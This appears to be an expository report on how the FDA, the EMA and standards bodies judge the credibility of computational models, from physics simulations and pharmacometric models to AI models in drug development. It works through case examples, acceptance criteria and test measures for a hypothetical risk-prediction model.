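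The judgement about the fourth setting needs the most care, because it applies an error estimate to conditions where nobody has checked it. Suppose two versions of the fitted formula agree exactly at the highest stress tested, but one has a β of 2.0 and the other a β of 2.4. At twice that stress, with the same exposure time, their predictions differ by a factor of 2^0.4, or about 1.3. That difference could decide whether a pump close to the limit passes.

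Goodin and Taskin's second case had less demanding requirements. Another team simulated blood flow in a heart with an implanted pump to learn which pump speeds would move enough blood and let the aortic valve open fully. The consequence was high because a wrong answer could contribute to a death, but the model's influence was low because animal tests and clinical trials would follow, so the risk was medium. To verify its code, the team compared results with exact solutions for two kinds of pipe flow and found errors below 2.4%. The simulation agreed best with the six validation experiments in the middle of the working range and worst at high pump speed. Some credibility factors fell short of the top score, but all met or exceeded the goals for medium risk. Goodin and Taskin note that top scores would be crucial if the model were to influence safety decisions.

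### When nobody can run the direct test

V&V 40 works best when engineers can build an experiment to match the simulation. ASME's newest official illustration, *An Example of Assessing Computational Model Credibility* (2026), is close to an ideal case because it models a standard mechanical test of part of a knee implant. For many medical questions, a matching experiment isn't possible. For example, a metal implant can heat up during an MRI scan, but it is very hard to use data from patients to validate a model of the damage this heating causes.

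The FDA wrote its final guidance on device modelling (2023), which shares its title with Pathmanathan's presentation, partly to deal with such cases. Pathmanathan explained that V&V 40 implicitly assumes validation against well-controlled bench tests planned in advance. The guidance keeps the standard's approach to risk but allows a wider range of credibility evidence, which the FDA defines as anything that could support a model's credibility. It has eight categories:

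1. Code verification results.
2. Calibration evidence, meaning how well the model fits the data that the modellers used to tune it.
3. Validation against bench tests.
4. Validation against animal or clinical data.
5. Population-based validation, which compares a group of virtual patients with data on a real population.
6. Emergent behaviour, where the model reproduces a known phenomenon that nobody built into it.
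7. Plausibility, meaning the reasons for the choice of equations, assumptions and inputs.
8. Calculation verification and uncertainty quantification under the conditions of the context of use.

The FDA recommends that every submission include some code verification, some calculation verification and some evidence that the model can reproduce the real world. Any of the three kinds of validation can provide that last item. Where validation isn't possible, a company can offer evidence from calibration, emergent behaviour or plausibility instead. Population-based validation is a compromise for a company that can't check each virtual patient against a real one. RegDesk gives the example of medical imaging, where researchers create virtual patients by varying the features of a model body, then statistically compare the simulated trial's results with a real trial's.

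Pathmanathan said the categories are not a ranking, but they differ in strength. Calibration is probably the weakest substitute, because a model with enough adjustable constants can fit almost any data. He said it often works best as a complement to validation. Emergent behaviour is more persuasive, since the modellers didn't tune the model to produce it. A plausibility argument can show that a model is reasonable, but not how large its errors are.

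The guidance has nine steps. After rating the risk, the company chooses its evidence, sets a target for each credibility factor and explains in writing why the planned evidence should be enough. The FDA recommends bringing this plan to the agency before doing the work. Afterwards, the company assesses whether the results are enough. If it misses a target, it may still argue that the model is adequate, for instance because the prediction is far from the danger point. Asked at the webinar whether simulation alone could support approval of a device in the highest risk class, FDA reviewer Finn Donaldson said this was possible in theory but would be quite challenging in practice.

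These methods were not meant for AI. The FDA limited the guidance to models built from first principles and excluded standalone statistical and machine-learning models. Pathmanathan stressed that the agency's drug centre had not reviewed the guidance, though he said the centre was interested in the V&V 40 approach.

### What carries over to AI

For its January 2025 draft on AI, the FDA borrowed V&V 40's concepts of question of interest, context of use and model risk, but not its credibility factors. The agency wrote its own recommendations for testing, which centre on the data, the training and the model's performance. The only reason it gives is that the standard originated in physics-based models. Trying to apply the engineering tests to a learned model, such as the software that grades liver biopsies, makes the reason clearer.

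Engineers modeling a pump can check their code against the known equations of fluid motion. Developers of the AI biopsy reader have no equivalent reference, because training sets the model's weights and nobody knows in advance what the right weights are. They can still check that the software loads each slide correctly, that the training program follows the stated algorithm, and that the same slide gets the same grade twice. These checks are worth doing because a bug in any of these places could ruin a trial, but a model could pass them all and still grade liver tissue badly. Calculation verification is even less useful, because the software isn't approximating the solution to an equation, so there is no approximation error that a finer mesh would reduce.

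Physics also limits how wrong a simulation can be. A sound flow simulation conserves mass, so apart from small numerical errors it can't predict that more blood leaves the pump than enters it. The biopsy reader has no such limits, so it could give a healthy sample the worst grade if a laboratory switches to a different stain.

Viceconti and colleagues made one of the more careful attempts to work out how far V&V 40 extends to other kinds of model. They split a model's error into three parts:

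observed − predicted = data error + knowledge error + numerical error

Data error comes from uncertain observations, knowledge error from what the model's builders don't understand about the world, and numerical error from solving the equations approximately. The engineering tests work only if data errors average out to zero over many experiments and numerical error is much smaller than knowledge error. Verification is meant to confirm the second condition. When both hold, the average gap between model and experiment estimates the knowledge error. The tests also assume that the scatter around this average comes only from the data, and that knowledge error stays small and fairly constant over a wide range of inputs before growing gradually.

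The last assumption lets an engineer rely on a model slightly beyond the conditions tested. A simulation that treats metal as perfectly elastic is accurate until the metal begins to yield, and then it gets steadily worse. Engineers know roughly when yielding begins. With a learned model, nobody may know where performance starts to fall, or whether it will fall gradually.

For machine learning, Viceconti and colleagues conclude that modellers can't assume data errors average out to zero. They add that evidence for such models is purely inductive, so the models are "never truly validated", and they cite an FDA proposal for continuous testing of AI in medical devices. They also argue that these models have no knowledge error, because the models generally don't rely on prior knowledge. That seems too generous, because somebody has to choose the inputs. If Drug A's sponsor leaves out a gene that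 causes the life-threatening reaction, carriers may be sent home however many patients the model is trained on.

Engineering models also rely on induction. The pump team inferred what would happen at an untested setting from what had happened at a tested one, but it had a physical reason to expect the same flow equations to hold at both. The developer of a learned model can often rely only on new cases resembling old ones, so the model's validity depends much more on the data it was trained on.

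For models that combine some mechanism with fitted data, Viceconti and colleagues recommend never trusting predictions for inputs outside the validated range, and validating at many points within it. This advice seems at least as sensible for a fully learned model, but it is much harder to follow. The pump has two main settings, flow and speed, so a few tests can cover much of its range. If Drug A's model uses 20 patient characteristics and laboratory values, and each can be low, normal or high, there are 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion. A new patient's values could each fall within the tested range even if that combination had never appeared in the data.

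For hybrid models, Pathmanathan recommended at the webinar separating the parts as far as possible, using the 2023 guidance for the physics and other FDA resources for the learned component. This is practical advice, but it can miss errors that arise when the parts are combined, so the combined model needs testing too. For example, if a learned model estimates a patient's blood flow and a simulation uses that estimate to predict damage, each may pass its own tests while a modest error in the first pushes the second outside its validated range.

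ASME's March 2026 list of standards for computer models includes guides to solid mechanics, fluid flow, nuclear power and choosing simulation software, but no standard for machine learning.

### Replacing animal tests

The FDA faces a similar problem in toxicology, where drug developers want to replace or reduce animal tests with what regulators call new approach methodologies. These include human cells in a dish, miniature organs on chips, chemical tests without cells, and computer models. In 2022 Congress clarified that such methods can support an application to begin human trials in place of animal studies. The FDA's draft *General Considerations for the Use of New Approach Methodologies in Drug Development* (March 2026) proposes a framework for validating them. Both this draft and the one from January 2025 are relevant to an AI model that predicts toxicity.

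The FDA defines validation here as establishing a method's accuracy, reliability and relevance for a specific context of use. It asks sponsors to define that context, such as choosing a first dose or deciding how closely to monitor trial participants. They should also show that the method reflects human biology, so a liver model made of cells should contain the relevant cell types and produce albumin as a liver does. The technical description should show that results are reproducible, include suitable control substances, and report how often the method correctly identifies toxic drugs and how often it correctly identifies safe ones. The method should also be fit for purpose, meaning it helps the agency make a regulatory decision.

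A method that hasn't been validated may still answer a particular safety concern, and FDA reviewers will consider its results together with everything else they know about the drug. Weaker proof may be enough for a method that only adds to other evidence, much as V&V 40 links testing to a model's influence. The FDA expects to gain more confidence in a method before formally adopting it as a replacement for an animal test.

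The hardest part is choosing the comparator. Where a traditional method exists, the FDA wants data showing that the new one characterises risk at least as well. Animal tests are the obvious benchmark, but they predict harm in people imperfectly. Suppose a sponsor has 100 drugs, of which 40 damage the human liver. An animal test correctly identifies 24 of the 40 harmful drugs and 48 of the 60 safe ones, so it is right about 72% of them. A new method correctly identifies 34 of the harmful drugs and 51 of the safe ones, so it is right about 85%. If the two methods' mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on only about 65% of the drugs. A sponsor that judged the new method by its agreement with the animal test would therefore conclude that it was poor, even though it is more accurate.

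A fair comparison scores both methods against what happened in people, which the FDA allows for by requesting the error rates of each. But the human data are incomplete, because sponsors rarely give people a drug that has badly harmed animals. Nobody learns whether such a drug would have harmed people too. A model trained or tested on drugs that reached human trials will therefore have few examples of the drugs it is most important to recognise.

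The FDA has gone furthest on skin allergy, where it has accepted tests on reconstructed human skin in place of tests on mice. Scientists know the chain of events that leads from a chemical binding to proteins to an allergic reaction, they have ways to assess how well the new methods predict it in people, and chemical regulators already had validated test guidelines. Like the equations for the pump, the known biology gives some reason to expect the method to hold for a new substance. An AI model that predicts toxicity from chemical structure alone lacks this mechanistic support, so it would need much stronger evidence of performance.

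The draft gives developers of such models little specific help. It covers computer models in principle, but most of its technical advice concerns cells, culture media and laboratory devices, and it doesn't mention AI. Industry groups support the FDA's aim but have asked for clearer instructions for validating the new methods, according to RAPS's *Industry says FDA guidance on animal testing needs work*. The FDA still listed the document as a draft in October 2026.

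## Precedents from pharmacometrics

Drug regulators were judging pharmacometric models long before they received AI models. Pharmacometric models describe mathematically how a drug moves through the body and acts on it. They are now part of most submissions, according to Musuamba Tshinanu (2022), an assessor who sits on EMA working parties. Sponsors use them to choose doses, to support dosing schedules that no large trial has compared, and to warn doctors about drug combinations that nobody has tested in people. In each case the model provides some of the evidence that would otherwise come from a clinical study, as AI models often do.

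### Three families of model

A population pharmacokinetic model describes how drug levels differ from one person to another. It usually centres on clearance, the volume of blood from which the body removes the drug each hour. A simple equation for one patient's clearance is:

CL = θ × (weight / 70)^0.75 × e^η

Here θ is the clearance of a typical 70 kg adult, and η is how far this patient's clearance departs from what weight alone would predict. Software uses blood samples from all the patients to estimate θ, the spread of η across patients, and the random scatter in the measurements. The exponent 0.75 reflects how metabolism tends to scale with body size, and modellers either fix it at that value or estimate it too.

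At a given dose, clearance determines exposure, which pharmacologists usually measure as the area under the curve of concentration against time (AUC). For an intravenous drug, AUC is the dose divided by clearance. If θ is 6 litres an hour, a 70 kg adult who receives 60 mg has an AUC of 10 mg·h/L. A 35 kg child weighs half as much but has about 59% of the adult's clearance, or 3.6 litres an hour. Half the adult dose therefore gives the child an AUC of about 8.4 mg·h/L, and the child would need about 36 mg to match the adult's AUC.

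Exposure-response models link those drug levels to benefit or harm. A common form is a curve that rises steeply and then flattens:

effect = maximum effect × C / (EC50 + C)

C is the concentration and EC50 is the concentration that gives half the maximum effect. If EC50 is 10, halving a patient's concentration from 90 to 45 reduces the effect only from 90% to 82% of the maximum, while halving it from 10 to 5 reduces the effect from 50% to 33%. A known weakness of these models is that low exposure and poor results can occur together even if the low exposure did no harm, because sicker patients may clear some drugs faster.

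Physiologically based pharmacokinetic (PBPK) models represent the body as a network of organs, such as the liver, kidneys and brain, connected by flowing blood (Li, Sun and Zhang, 2025, *The Evolution and Future Directions of PBPK Modeling in FDA Regulatory Review*). Modellers take organ sizes and blood flows from physiology and the drug's properties largely from laboratory experiments. The other two families mostly summarise data from patients who took the drug, whereas a PBPK model can also simulate conditions that no patient has yet been in.

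Sponsors mostly use PBPK models to predict interactions between drugs. If an enzyme carries out a fraction f of a drug's clearance and a second drug blocks that enzyme completely, clearance falls to 1 − f of its old value, so exposure rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f). If f is 0.5, exposure doubles. Real models also account for partial blocking, concentrations that change over time, and enzymes in the gut wall, but f still has a large effect on the predicted exposure.

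### How reviewers check them

Residual plots are the simplest check. A residual is the difference between a measured concentration and the model's prediction. The modeller plots residuals against time, concentration or a characteristic such as weight, and they should scatter evenly around zero. If the model underpredicts nearly every sample from the first hour after someone takes a tablet, it probably describes absorption incorrectly.

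In a visual predictive check, the modeller simulates the whole trial many times, perhaps 1,000, and plots the range that contains the middle 90% of simulated concentrations at each time. About 10% of the real measurements should fall outside that range. If 25% do, the model understates how much patients vary, and if almost none do, it overstates the variation. A reviewer who cares about toxicity will look most closely at the upper edge of the range.

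A model can pass both checks and still fail on new patients, because modellers usually run the checks on the same data they used to fit the model. External validation, which tests the model on independent data, is a harder test. In the EMA's text of M15, ICH encourages external validation for all models and says it can be essential in some cases.

In a sensitivity analysis, the modeller changes an input whose value is poorly known, such as the fraction f, and sees how much the prediction changes. If it changes a lot, the reviewer can see that the conclusion depends on the laboratory measurement of that input.

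Reviewers with working files can also run the model themselves and test assumptions the sponsor left out. M15 recommends that sponsors submit the data, scripts and other files behind their evidence or keep them available for review. The EMA's 2018 guideline on PBPK reports already required executable simulation files, according to *Adapting modeling and simulation credibility standards to computational systems biology*.

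Most sponsors build PBPK models on commercial platforms that contain both the equations and a library of physiological data. The EMA's *Guideline on the reporting of physiologically based pharmacokinetic (PBPK) modelling and simulation* therefore calls for two assessments, one of the platform's ability to do this type of simulation and one of the model of the particular drug. Kotzagiorgis (2023) said in a talk for the EMA that the agency generally asks for evidence on the platform when the regulatory impact is medium or high.

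### Pembrolizumab every six weeks

Pembrolizumab, which Merck sells as Keytruda, is an antibody that helps the immune system attack tumours. Early studies dosed it by body weight. *Evaluation of dosing strategy for pembrolizumab for oncology indications* (Freshwater, Kondic and colleagues, 2017) used a population model and exposure-response results to look for a fixed dose that would keep patients in the range of near-maximal benefit and acceptable safety. The usual schedule became 200 mg every three weeks. Merck then sought approval for 400 mg every six weeks, which would halve the number of infusions.

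The total dose stays the same under this change, so average exposure should too, but the peaks are higher and the troughs lower. *Extended-Interval Dosing Strategy of Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Lung Cancer* describes a model of a similar antibody, nivolumab, that used data from 3,817 patients. The model predicted that 480 mg every four weeks would give troughs 16% lower and peaks 45% higher than a weight-based dose every two weeks. The predicted peaks were still below those at the highest dose patients had tolerated in earlier trials. This approach, which modellers call exposure matching, works if the trough is high enough to keep the benefit and the peak is no higher than levels already known to be tolerable.

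Regulators reacted differently to Merck's modelling. The European Commission approved the six-week schedule in March 2019. The FDA turned it down in February 2020, and Merck (2020) did not give the agency's reason when it announced the decision. Merck resubmitted on 23 April 2020, arguing that fewer visits would protect cancer patients during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the FDA approved the schedule five days later.

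According to the FDA (2020), the approval rested on pharmacokinetic modelling and exposure-response analyses that compared predicted exposure with exposures observed in patients. JHOP's *FDA approves new 400 mg every 6 weeks dosing regimen of Keytruda* also reports some trial evidence, from an interim analysis of KEYNOTE-555, which enrolled 101 patients with advanced melanoma. Of the first 44 patients, 39% had tumours that shrank enough to count as a response (confidence interval 24% to 55%). Because that interval is wide and the trial had no comparison group, it could not show that the two schedules work equally well. The approval was conditional, and Merck noted that the FDA might require confirmatory trials for it to continue.

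It is unclear whether the trial data, the pandemic or something else in the resubmission changed the FDA's mind. *Pembrolizumab 400 mg every 6 weeks as first-line therapy for advanced melanoma* later reported that measured exposures in KEYNOTE-555 matched the model's predictions, both in the first treatment cycle and once drug levels had settled.

### Interactions: accepted in part, or refused

Li and colleagues read the FDA's reviews of PBPK models for drugs approved in 2024, including seladelpar, a treatment for a chronic liver disease. The seladelpar model's predicted drug levels were within 0.8 to 1.25 times the observed ones. The model predicted that a strong blocker of the enzyme CYP2C9 would raise seladelpar exposure 3.71-fold, enough that the combination should be avoided. Reviewers accepted the model as support for statements about enzyme interactions in the drug's label.

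The sponsor had no clinical data on combining seladelpar with strong blockers of two other enzymes, CYP3A and CYP2C8, so it used sensitivity analysis. Even under the deliberately pessimistic assumption of extreme blocking, predicted exposure rose by at most 1.84-fold and 1.95-fold, respectively, just under the twofold rise that would have caused concern.

The same model poorly predicted interactions involving transporters, the proteins that carry drugs into and out of cells. When patients took seladelpar with probenecid, which blocks some of these proteins, total exposure to seladelpar doubled and its peak concentration rose 4.69-fold. The model had predicted rises of 4% and 9%. Reviewers judged this part of the model incomplete but did not consider the fault critical for the model's intended use. This is an example of judging credibility for a specific context of use, since a single overall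 grade for the model would have been wrong for either enzymes or transporters.

The sponsor of deuruxolitinib, a drug for hair loss, had to revise its mechanistic model after a clinical study contradicted it. Laboratory tests had suggested that CYP3A4 was responsible for about 87% of the drug's metabolism. By the simple formula above, blocking that enzyme completely should raise exposure by 1/(1 − 0.87), or 7.7-fold. In the clinical study, a strong blocker raised exposure only 1.27-fold. The sponsor lowered CYP3A4's share to 21%, which gives 1/(1 − 0.21), or 1.27, and assigned 76% to CYP2C9. Part of the model was therefore fitted to clinical data, and the FDA accepted the revised version for dosing advice. Li and colleagues object that the sponsor never explained why the laboratory result was so far off.

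The FDA refused to rely on the model for acoramidis, a heart drug. The sponsor hoped to avoid a clinical study of whether acoramidis raises levels of other drugs by blocking the enzyme CYP2C9. The model's prediction depended heavily on one laboratory constant, which measures how strongly acoramidis blocks the enzyme. Lowering the constant tenfold changed the predicted rise in the other drug's level from above twofold to above fivefold. Tenfold is a large change, but the sponsor had no clinical data to rule it out. Reviewers recommended doing the clinical study.

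In laboratory tests, the breast cancer drug inavolisib both blocked the enzyme CYP3A and caused cells to make more of it. The sponsor wanted to use a model to predict the net effect, and validated the model against palbociclib, a cancer drug that CYP3A only partly clears. Reviewers examined a simulation in which inavolisib increased CYP3A as much as possible. Exposure to midazolam, a sedative that is very sensitive to CYP3A, fell by half, but exposure to palbociclib hardly changed. The model could therefore have passed the sponsor's test even if it badly misestimated this increase. The FDA asked for clinical interaction studies here too.

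It approved both medicines anyway. If a model fails, the sponsor can often still run the study that the model was meant to replace.

### How often agencies accept PBPK models

PBPK submissions were already common a decade ago. *Recent Advances in Development and Application of Physiologically-Based Pharmacokinetic (PBPK) Models* reports 136 submissions to the FDA from 2008 to October 2014, and Luzon (2017) found 117 EMA procedures up to the end of 2015 that referred to a PBPK model. Li and colleagues found PBPK modelling in the applications for 65 (26.5%) of the 245 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2020 to 2024. The share fell to 12% in 2024, and they could only suggest reasons for the fall. Of the 116 separate uses, 95 concerned drug interactions and about three concerned children's doses. The sample includes only approved drugs, so it provides no information about models in applications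 that failed.

The EMA has been harder to satisfy. Its own review, *Current Use of Physiologically Based Pharmacokinetic modeling in New Medicinal Product Approvals* (Paul et al., 2025), covered 95 full applications approved in 2022 and 2023. PBPK models appeared in 25 of them, and the agency considered most of the models not qualified for their intended uses, so they could not serve as key evidence.

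Some of those refusals may have been more about the platform than the drug. Certara, which sells the Simcyp platform, says that many sponsors had interaction assessments rejected because nobody had qualified the software. Certara has a commercial interest in this explanation, but the explanation is consistent with the EMA's requirement for separate evidence on the platform. The EMA has since qualified Simcyp. Certara announced the decision in August 2025 and said Simcyp was the first PBPK platform to be qualified. Sponsors who use it within the qualified scope should no longer have to justify the platform in each submission.

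The best evidence on whether regulators scrutinise more influential models more closely comes from models of children's doses. In *Usage and regulatory acceptance of PBPK models in paediatric drug applications*, Yu, Ursino and colleagues found 25 cases in EMA reports from 2015 to 2024 and rated each model's influence using M15's categories. The EMA accepted 14 of the models: 6 of 8 with low influence, 5 of 9 with medium influence and 3 of 8 with high influence. With so few cases, the trend could be due to chance, and the researchers assigned the ratings afterwards from reports that also gave the outcome. The main stated reason for rejection was a lack of data to evaluate the model.

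### The twofold criterion

The accuracy criteria for these models can be loose. For drug interactions, modellers often count a prediction as successful if it is within a factor of two of the observed ratio of exposure with the second drug to exposure without it. If the second drug raises exposure 1.2-fold, any prediction from 0.6 to 2.4 passes, so a successful prediction could be anything from a 40% fall in exposure to more than a doubling. A doctor might raise the dose based on the lowest of these predictions and halve it based on the highest.

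A model that always predicts no interaction (a ratio of 1) passes whenever the true ratio is between 0.5 and 2. If 20 of 30 test cases are interactions this weak, that useless model scores 67%.

Guest and colleagues proposed tighter limits in 2011. For an observed ratio R of 1 or more, a prediction passes if it lies between R/L and R × L, where:

L = (δ + 2(R − 1)) / R

The term δ allows for ordinary variation between clinical studies. With no variation, δ is 1, so for an observed ratio of 1.2, L is 1.4/1.2 and the limits are 1.03 and 1.40. Many modellers instead set δ at 1.25, which widens the limits to 0.87 and 1.65. *Comprehensive Physiologically Based Pharmacokinetic Model to Assess Drug–Drug Interactions of Phenytoin* uses this value for a drug whose exposure varies by about 20%.

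| Observed ratio | Twofold | Guest, δ = 1 | Guest, δ = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.60–2.40 | 1.03–1.40 | 0.87–1.65 |
| 2 | 1.00–4.00 | 1.33–3.00 | 1.23–3.25 |
| 5 | 2.50–10.00 | 2.78–9.00 | 2.70–9.25 |

The limits approach the twofold rule as interactions get stronger. *Physiologically Based Pharmacokinetic Modeling of Rosuvastatin to Predict Transporter-Mediated Drug-Drug Interactions* explains that this is deliberate, because the twofold rule was biased towards success when interactions were weak. A prediction of no interaction fails whenever there is one if δ is 1, but still passes for interactions up to 1.5-fold if δ is 1.25.

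The choice between the twofold test and the Guest limits can change the score of the same model. *Coproporphyrin I PBPK model in the open systems pharmacology suite enables precise prediction of interactions* reports 30 predicted exposure ratios, of which 27 (90%) pass the twofold test and 25 (83%) fall within the Guest limits. Neither rule is based on how an error would affect a patient. Predicting a 1.65-fold interaction when the actual one is 1.2-fold may be harmless for a drug with a wide safety margin but misleading for one with a narrow margin.

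### Towards common rules

Agencies and companies have had to agree on vocabulary as well as standards. In the workshop report *Physiologically Based Biopharmaceutics Modelling*, regulators from Britain and Belgium acknowledge that earlier guidance caused confusion by using "validation", "verification" and "qualification" inconsistently.

The FDA's meeting programme for model-informed drug development (MIDD) lets sponsors settle some of these questions case by case. Pharma Now's *FDA launches ICH M15 MIDD guidance reshaping IND submission strategy* reports that the agency accepts one or two requests a quarter and holds an initial meeting and a follow-up on the same issues for each. The agency gives priority to dose selection, trial simulation and predictions of safety from mechanistic models. The programme runs through fiscal year 2027. At four to eight requests a year, it can reach only a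 small share of the sponsors who use models, so other sponsors probably benefit mainly from the experience that reviewers gain.

M15 applies much more widely. Besides its assessment table, it calls for verification, validation and applicability assessment, as V&V 40 does, but describes them broadly enough to cover any kind of model. Validation can draw on prior knowledge as well as data, and applicability covers whether the data and the model are adequate for each intended use. The FDA reviewed seladelpar before M15 was final, but these terms fit the case well. The model's agreement with observed drug levels counts as validation, and the model was applicable to enzyme interactions but not to transporter interactions.

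Sponsors should also justify any data they leave out and assess whether the omission causes bias. They should consider alternatives to their main assumptions, test how much the results depend on each assumption, and carry the uncertainty into their simulations. Under M15, sponsors propose technical criteria that suit the question and the model's risk, rather than having to meet a set numerical threshold. This avoids applying one twofold rule to every drug but leaves more to negotiation.

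M15 lists AI and machine learning among its methods and includes overfitting as an issue to consider. An overfitted model has fitted random quirks of its training data and performs worse on new data. The guideline gives no detailed test for overfitting because ICH kept the whole section general. Under the guideline, every model should at least meet the accepted standards for its method, where they exist. Population pharmacokinetics has such standards, but a sponsor will have trouble finding any for many uses of AI in drug development.

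### First doses in people

The FDA's June 2026 draft *Quantitative Systems Pharmacology (QSP)-Based Dose Selection for Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level* covers the use of QSP to choose the first dose that anyone receives. QSP is a more ambitious kind of mechanistic model that represents a drug's effects on cells, signals and disease as well as its concentration. The draft focuses on the lowest dose likely to have any biological effect, which is a cautious starting point for drugs that could be dangerous at doses that look safe in animals.

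A basic version of the calculation accounts only for binding. The share of targets that a drug occupies is C/(C + K), where C is the drug's concentration and K is the concentration that occupies half of the targets. If K is 9 units and the sponsor wants no more than 10% occupancy, the concentration must not exceed 1 unit. This calculation may be too simple for an antibody that links an immune cell to a tumour cell, because the antibody's effect depends on binding both cells and on how strongly the immune cell then responds. A quantitative systems pharmacology (QSP) model can include those steps.

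The FDA (2026) presents the draft as part of its move away from using animal toxicology to choose first doses. AABB's *FDA Releases Three Draft Guidances on Drug and Biologic Development* (2026) reports that the agency sees particular value in the approach for potent drugs that activate T cells or release cytokines, the signalling proteins that can set off dangerous inflammation. Al-Faruque's *Industry seeks clarity, flexibility, harmonization in guidance for QSP approach for clinical trials* (2026) reports that industry groups have asked for more clarity, more freedom to change doses in early trials and closer agreement with international standards.

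Nobody can validate such a prediction against human data on the same drug, because none exist yet. Sponsors can test the model on related drugs that people have already taken, but the prediction for the new drug still depends on the model's biology being right. Regulators may also have seen only some of the models in use. Manolis notes in *HMA/EMA multi-stakeholder workshop on reporting and qualification of mechanistic models* that companies use QSP widely in research but don't always report it to regulators.

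### What the precedent is worth for AI

Regulators came to trust pharmacometric models partly because many had a mechanism that reviewers could question. For example, the FDA could identify the constant that made the acoramidis prediction doubtful and the study that would resolve the doubt. A neural network making the same prediction would have given reviewers little to examine beyond a test score.

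PBPK models also gained credibility through repeated use. For years, sponsors have used them to make the same kind of prediction about the same few enzymes, and clinical studies have often tested those predictions. Reviewers have learned that predictions about enzyme inhibition tend to be more accurate than those about enzyme induction or transporters. An AI model that a sponsor builds to pick low-risk patients for one trial has no comparable history.

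Simcyp was the platform in 80% of the FDA applications that Li and colleagues studied, so reviewers repeatedly see the same equations and physiological data. However, a fault in a shared platform affects everyone who uses it. The FDA would not accept predictions of how the cancer drug vorasidenib affects bupropion, because Simcyp's own model of bupropion lacked validation. AI developers also share software, but the common libraries mostly supply training tools. A model's weights hold what it has learned, and they may be new with every submission.

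AI developers can fairly reply that regulators have accepted empirical models too. The case for pembrolizumab's six-week dose used population and exposure-response models, which do not simulate organs. The models that the FDA refused for acoramidis and inavolisib were mechanistic. Mechanistic models can also be harder to validate. In *Developing Clinically Relevant Dissolution Specifications (CRDSs) for Oral Drug Products*, Aris Dokoumetzidis, describing the EMA's experience, called PBPK models more difficult to validate than data-driven population models. Musuamba Tshinanu has suggested that the risk-based credibility framework suits both mechanistic and empirical models.

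This reply is right that a mechanism is neither necessary nor sufficient, but the empirical models that regulators accepted were easier to inspect than many AI models. They had few parameters, and parameters such as clearance have a physical meaning, so a reviewer can compare their values with those for other drugs. Pembrolizumab's modellers also had data from 2,993 patients and predicted exposures close to those already observed. A sponsor with an AI model could claim this precedent if it had plentiful data, made predictions within the range of those data and tested the model on independent patients.

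The precedent offers much less support for predictions about patients unlike any in the data. PBPK models are based on physiological mechanisms, yet Yu and colleagues found only two cases in ten years in which the EMA accepted one to set children's doses without observations in children.

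## Planning and running the tests of an AI model

Without a track record or interpretable parameters to go on, reviewers have to base most of their trust in an AI model on tests. Steps 4 and 5 of the FDA's draft guidance cover these tests. In step 4, the sponsor writes a credibility assessment plan, which describes the model and how the sponsor will test it. In step 5, the sponsor carries out the plan. The FDA gives step 4 about six pages and step 5 a single paragraph, which seems about right, because before running a test the sponsor has already made most of the choices that determine what it can prove.

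### What the plan contains

The plan first describes the model's inputs, outputs and architecture, such as the type of neural network. For Drug A, the inputs are each participant's baseline characteristics and laboratory values, and the output is the risk of a life-threatening reaction. The sponsor also explains how it selected these inputs and why it chose this kind of model.

The FDA's list includes the loss function, the quantity that training is designed to minimize. It therefore determines which mistakes the model learns to avoid. If Drug A's developers count every mistake equally and only 5% of participants react, training can achieve a low loss by rating nearly everyone as low risk.

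Development data consist of training data and tuning data. Developers use training data to set the model's weights, and tuning data to compare a few trained candidates and choose between designs. Many developers call the tuning data "validation data". The FDA avoids that usage, so a reviewer who reads that a model has been "validated" should check which data the developers mean.

The sponsor has to show that these data are relevant and reliable. For Drug A, people in the earlier trials should resemble those in the new one, and enough of them should have had the reaction. If 5% had it, 1,000 earlier participants would provide only about 50 cases for the model to learn from. The plan should say how the sponsor collected, cleaned, labelled and divided the data, and who or what decided that a participant had reacted.

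The EMA's reflection paper allows developers to enlarge a training set with altered images or synthetic records, and suggests they consider over-sampling rare groups. However, the draft *Annex 22* advises against using generative AI to create test data or their labels. PIC/S, an international scheme of medicines inspectorates, published the draft with the European Commission in July 2025. The annex covers AI in medicines manufacturing, so it would apply to Drug B's camera but not to Drug A's model. It is still useful for Drug A because it describes testing in more practical detail than the FDA does.

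The FDA asks sponsors to describe how the model was trained, including the learning method, main settings, software versions and steps taken to prevent overfitting. It also asks whether the developers started from a pre-trained model and, if so, what data that model was trained on. Some sponsors won't be able to answer. *Clinically grounded evaluation of large language models for traditional Chinese medicine* (2026) reports that complete training data were not publicly available for any of the models it covered, so researchers couldn't check whether the data included the public examination questions used to test the models. A sponsor that uses a commercial language model to extract symptoms from clinical notes has the same problem, but can reduce it by testing on notes that doctors wrote after the model's training ended. For third-party models in high-risk uses, the EMA expects the manufacturer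 to have supplied the development details through the agency's qualification process.

### Choosing measures for Drug A

The FDA lists about ten possible performance measures and doesn't say which to use. An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice matters. Suppose Drug A's sponsor tests its model on 2,000 participants, all of whom stay in the clinic, and 5% of them have the reaction.

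| | Reaction | No reaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model would keep in clinic | 95 | 760 | 855 |
| Model would send home | 5 | 1,140 | 1,145 |
| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the reaction whom the model correctly identifies, here 95 of 100, or 95%. Specificity is the share of people without the reaction whom it correctly clears, here 1,140 of 1,900, or 60%. Raising one usually lowers the other. If the developers lower the risk score at which a participant has to stay in the clinic, the model will catch more reactions, but more people will stay unnecessarily. The developers should therefore fix that threshold before the test.

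Predictive values start from the model's answer instead. The positive predictive value is the share of people flagged as high risk who react, which is 95 of 855, or 11%. The negative predictive value is the share of people cleared as low risk who don't react, which is 1,140 of 1,145, or 99.56%. The other 0.44% are the five people who would have the reaction at home. The negative predictive value is the most important number in the table because the question of interest is who can safely leave.

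Other common measures would mislead a reviewer here. The model's overall accuracy is only 62%, while a useless model that sent everyone home would score 95%. The F1 score, which is on the FDA's list, combines sensitivity with positive predictive value and comes to 0.20 out of 1. It ignores the 1,140 people whom the model correctly sends home, even though identifying them is the model's purpose. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) calls ignoring true negatives an important flaw in a measure for models that support clinical decisions. The EMA suggests the Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses all four cells of the table and copes better with rare outcomes. The model scores 0.24 on this measure, where 1 is perfect. This is also low, because the coefficient does not take into account that a missed reaction is far worse than an unnecessary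 night in the clinic.

A measure of clinical utility includes that judgement. The model spares 1,140 people an unnecessary stay and misses five reactions, so it does more good than harm only if one missed reaction is less bad than 228 unnecessary stays. The relevant question is how to weigh these two harms, and doctors and patients may answer it differently.

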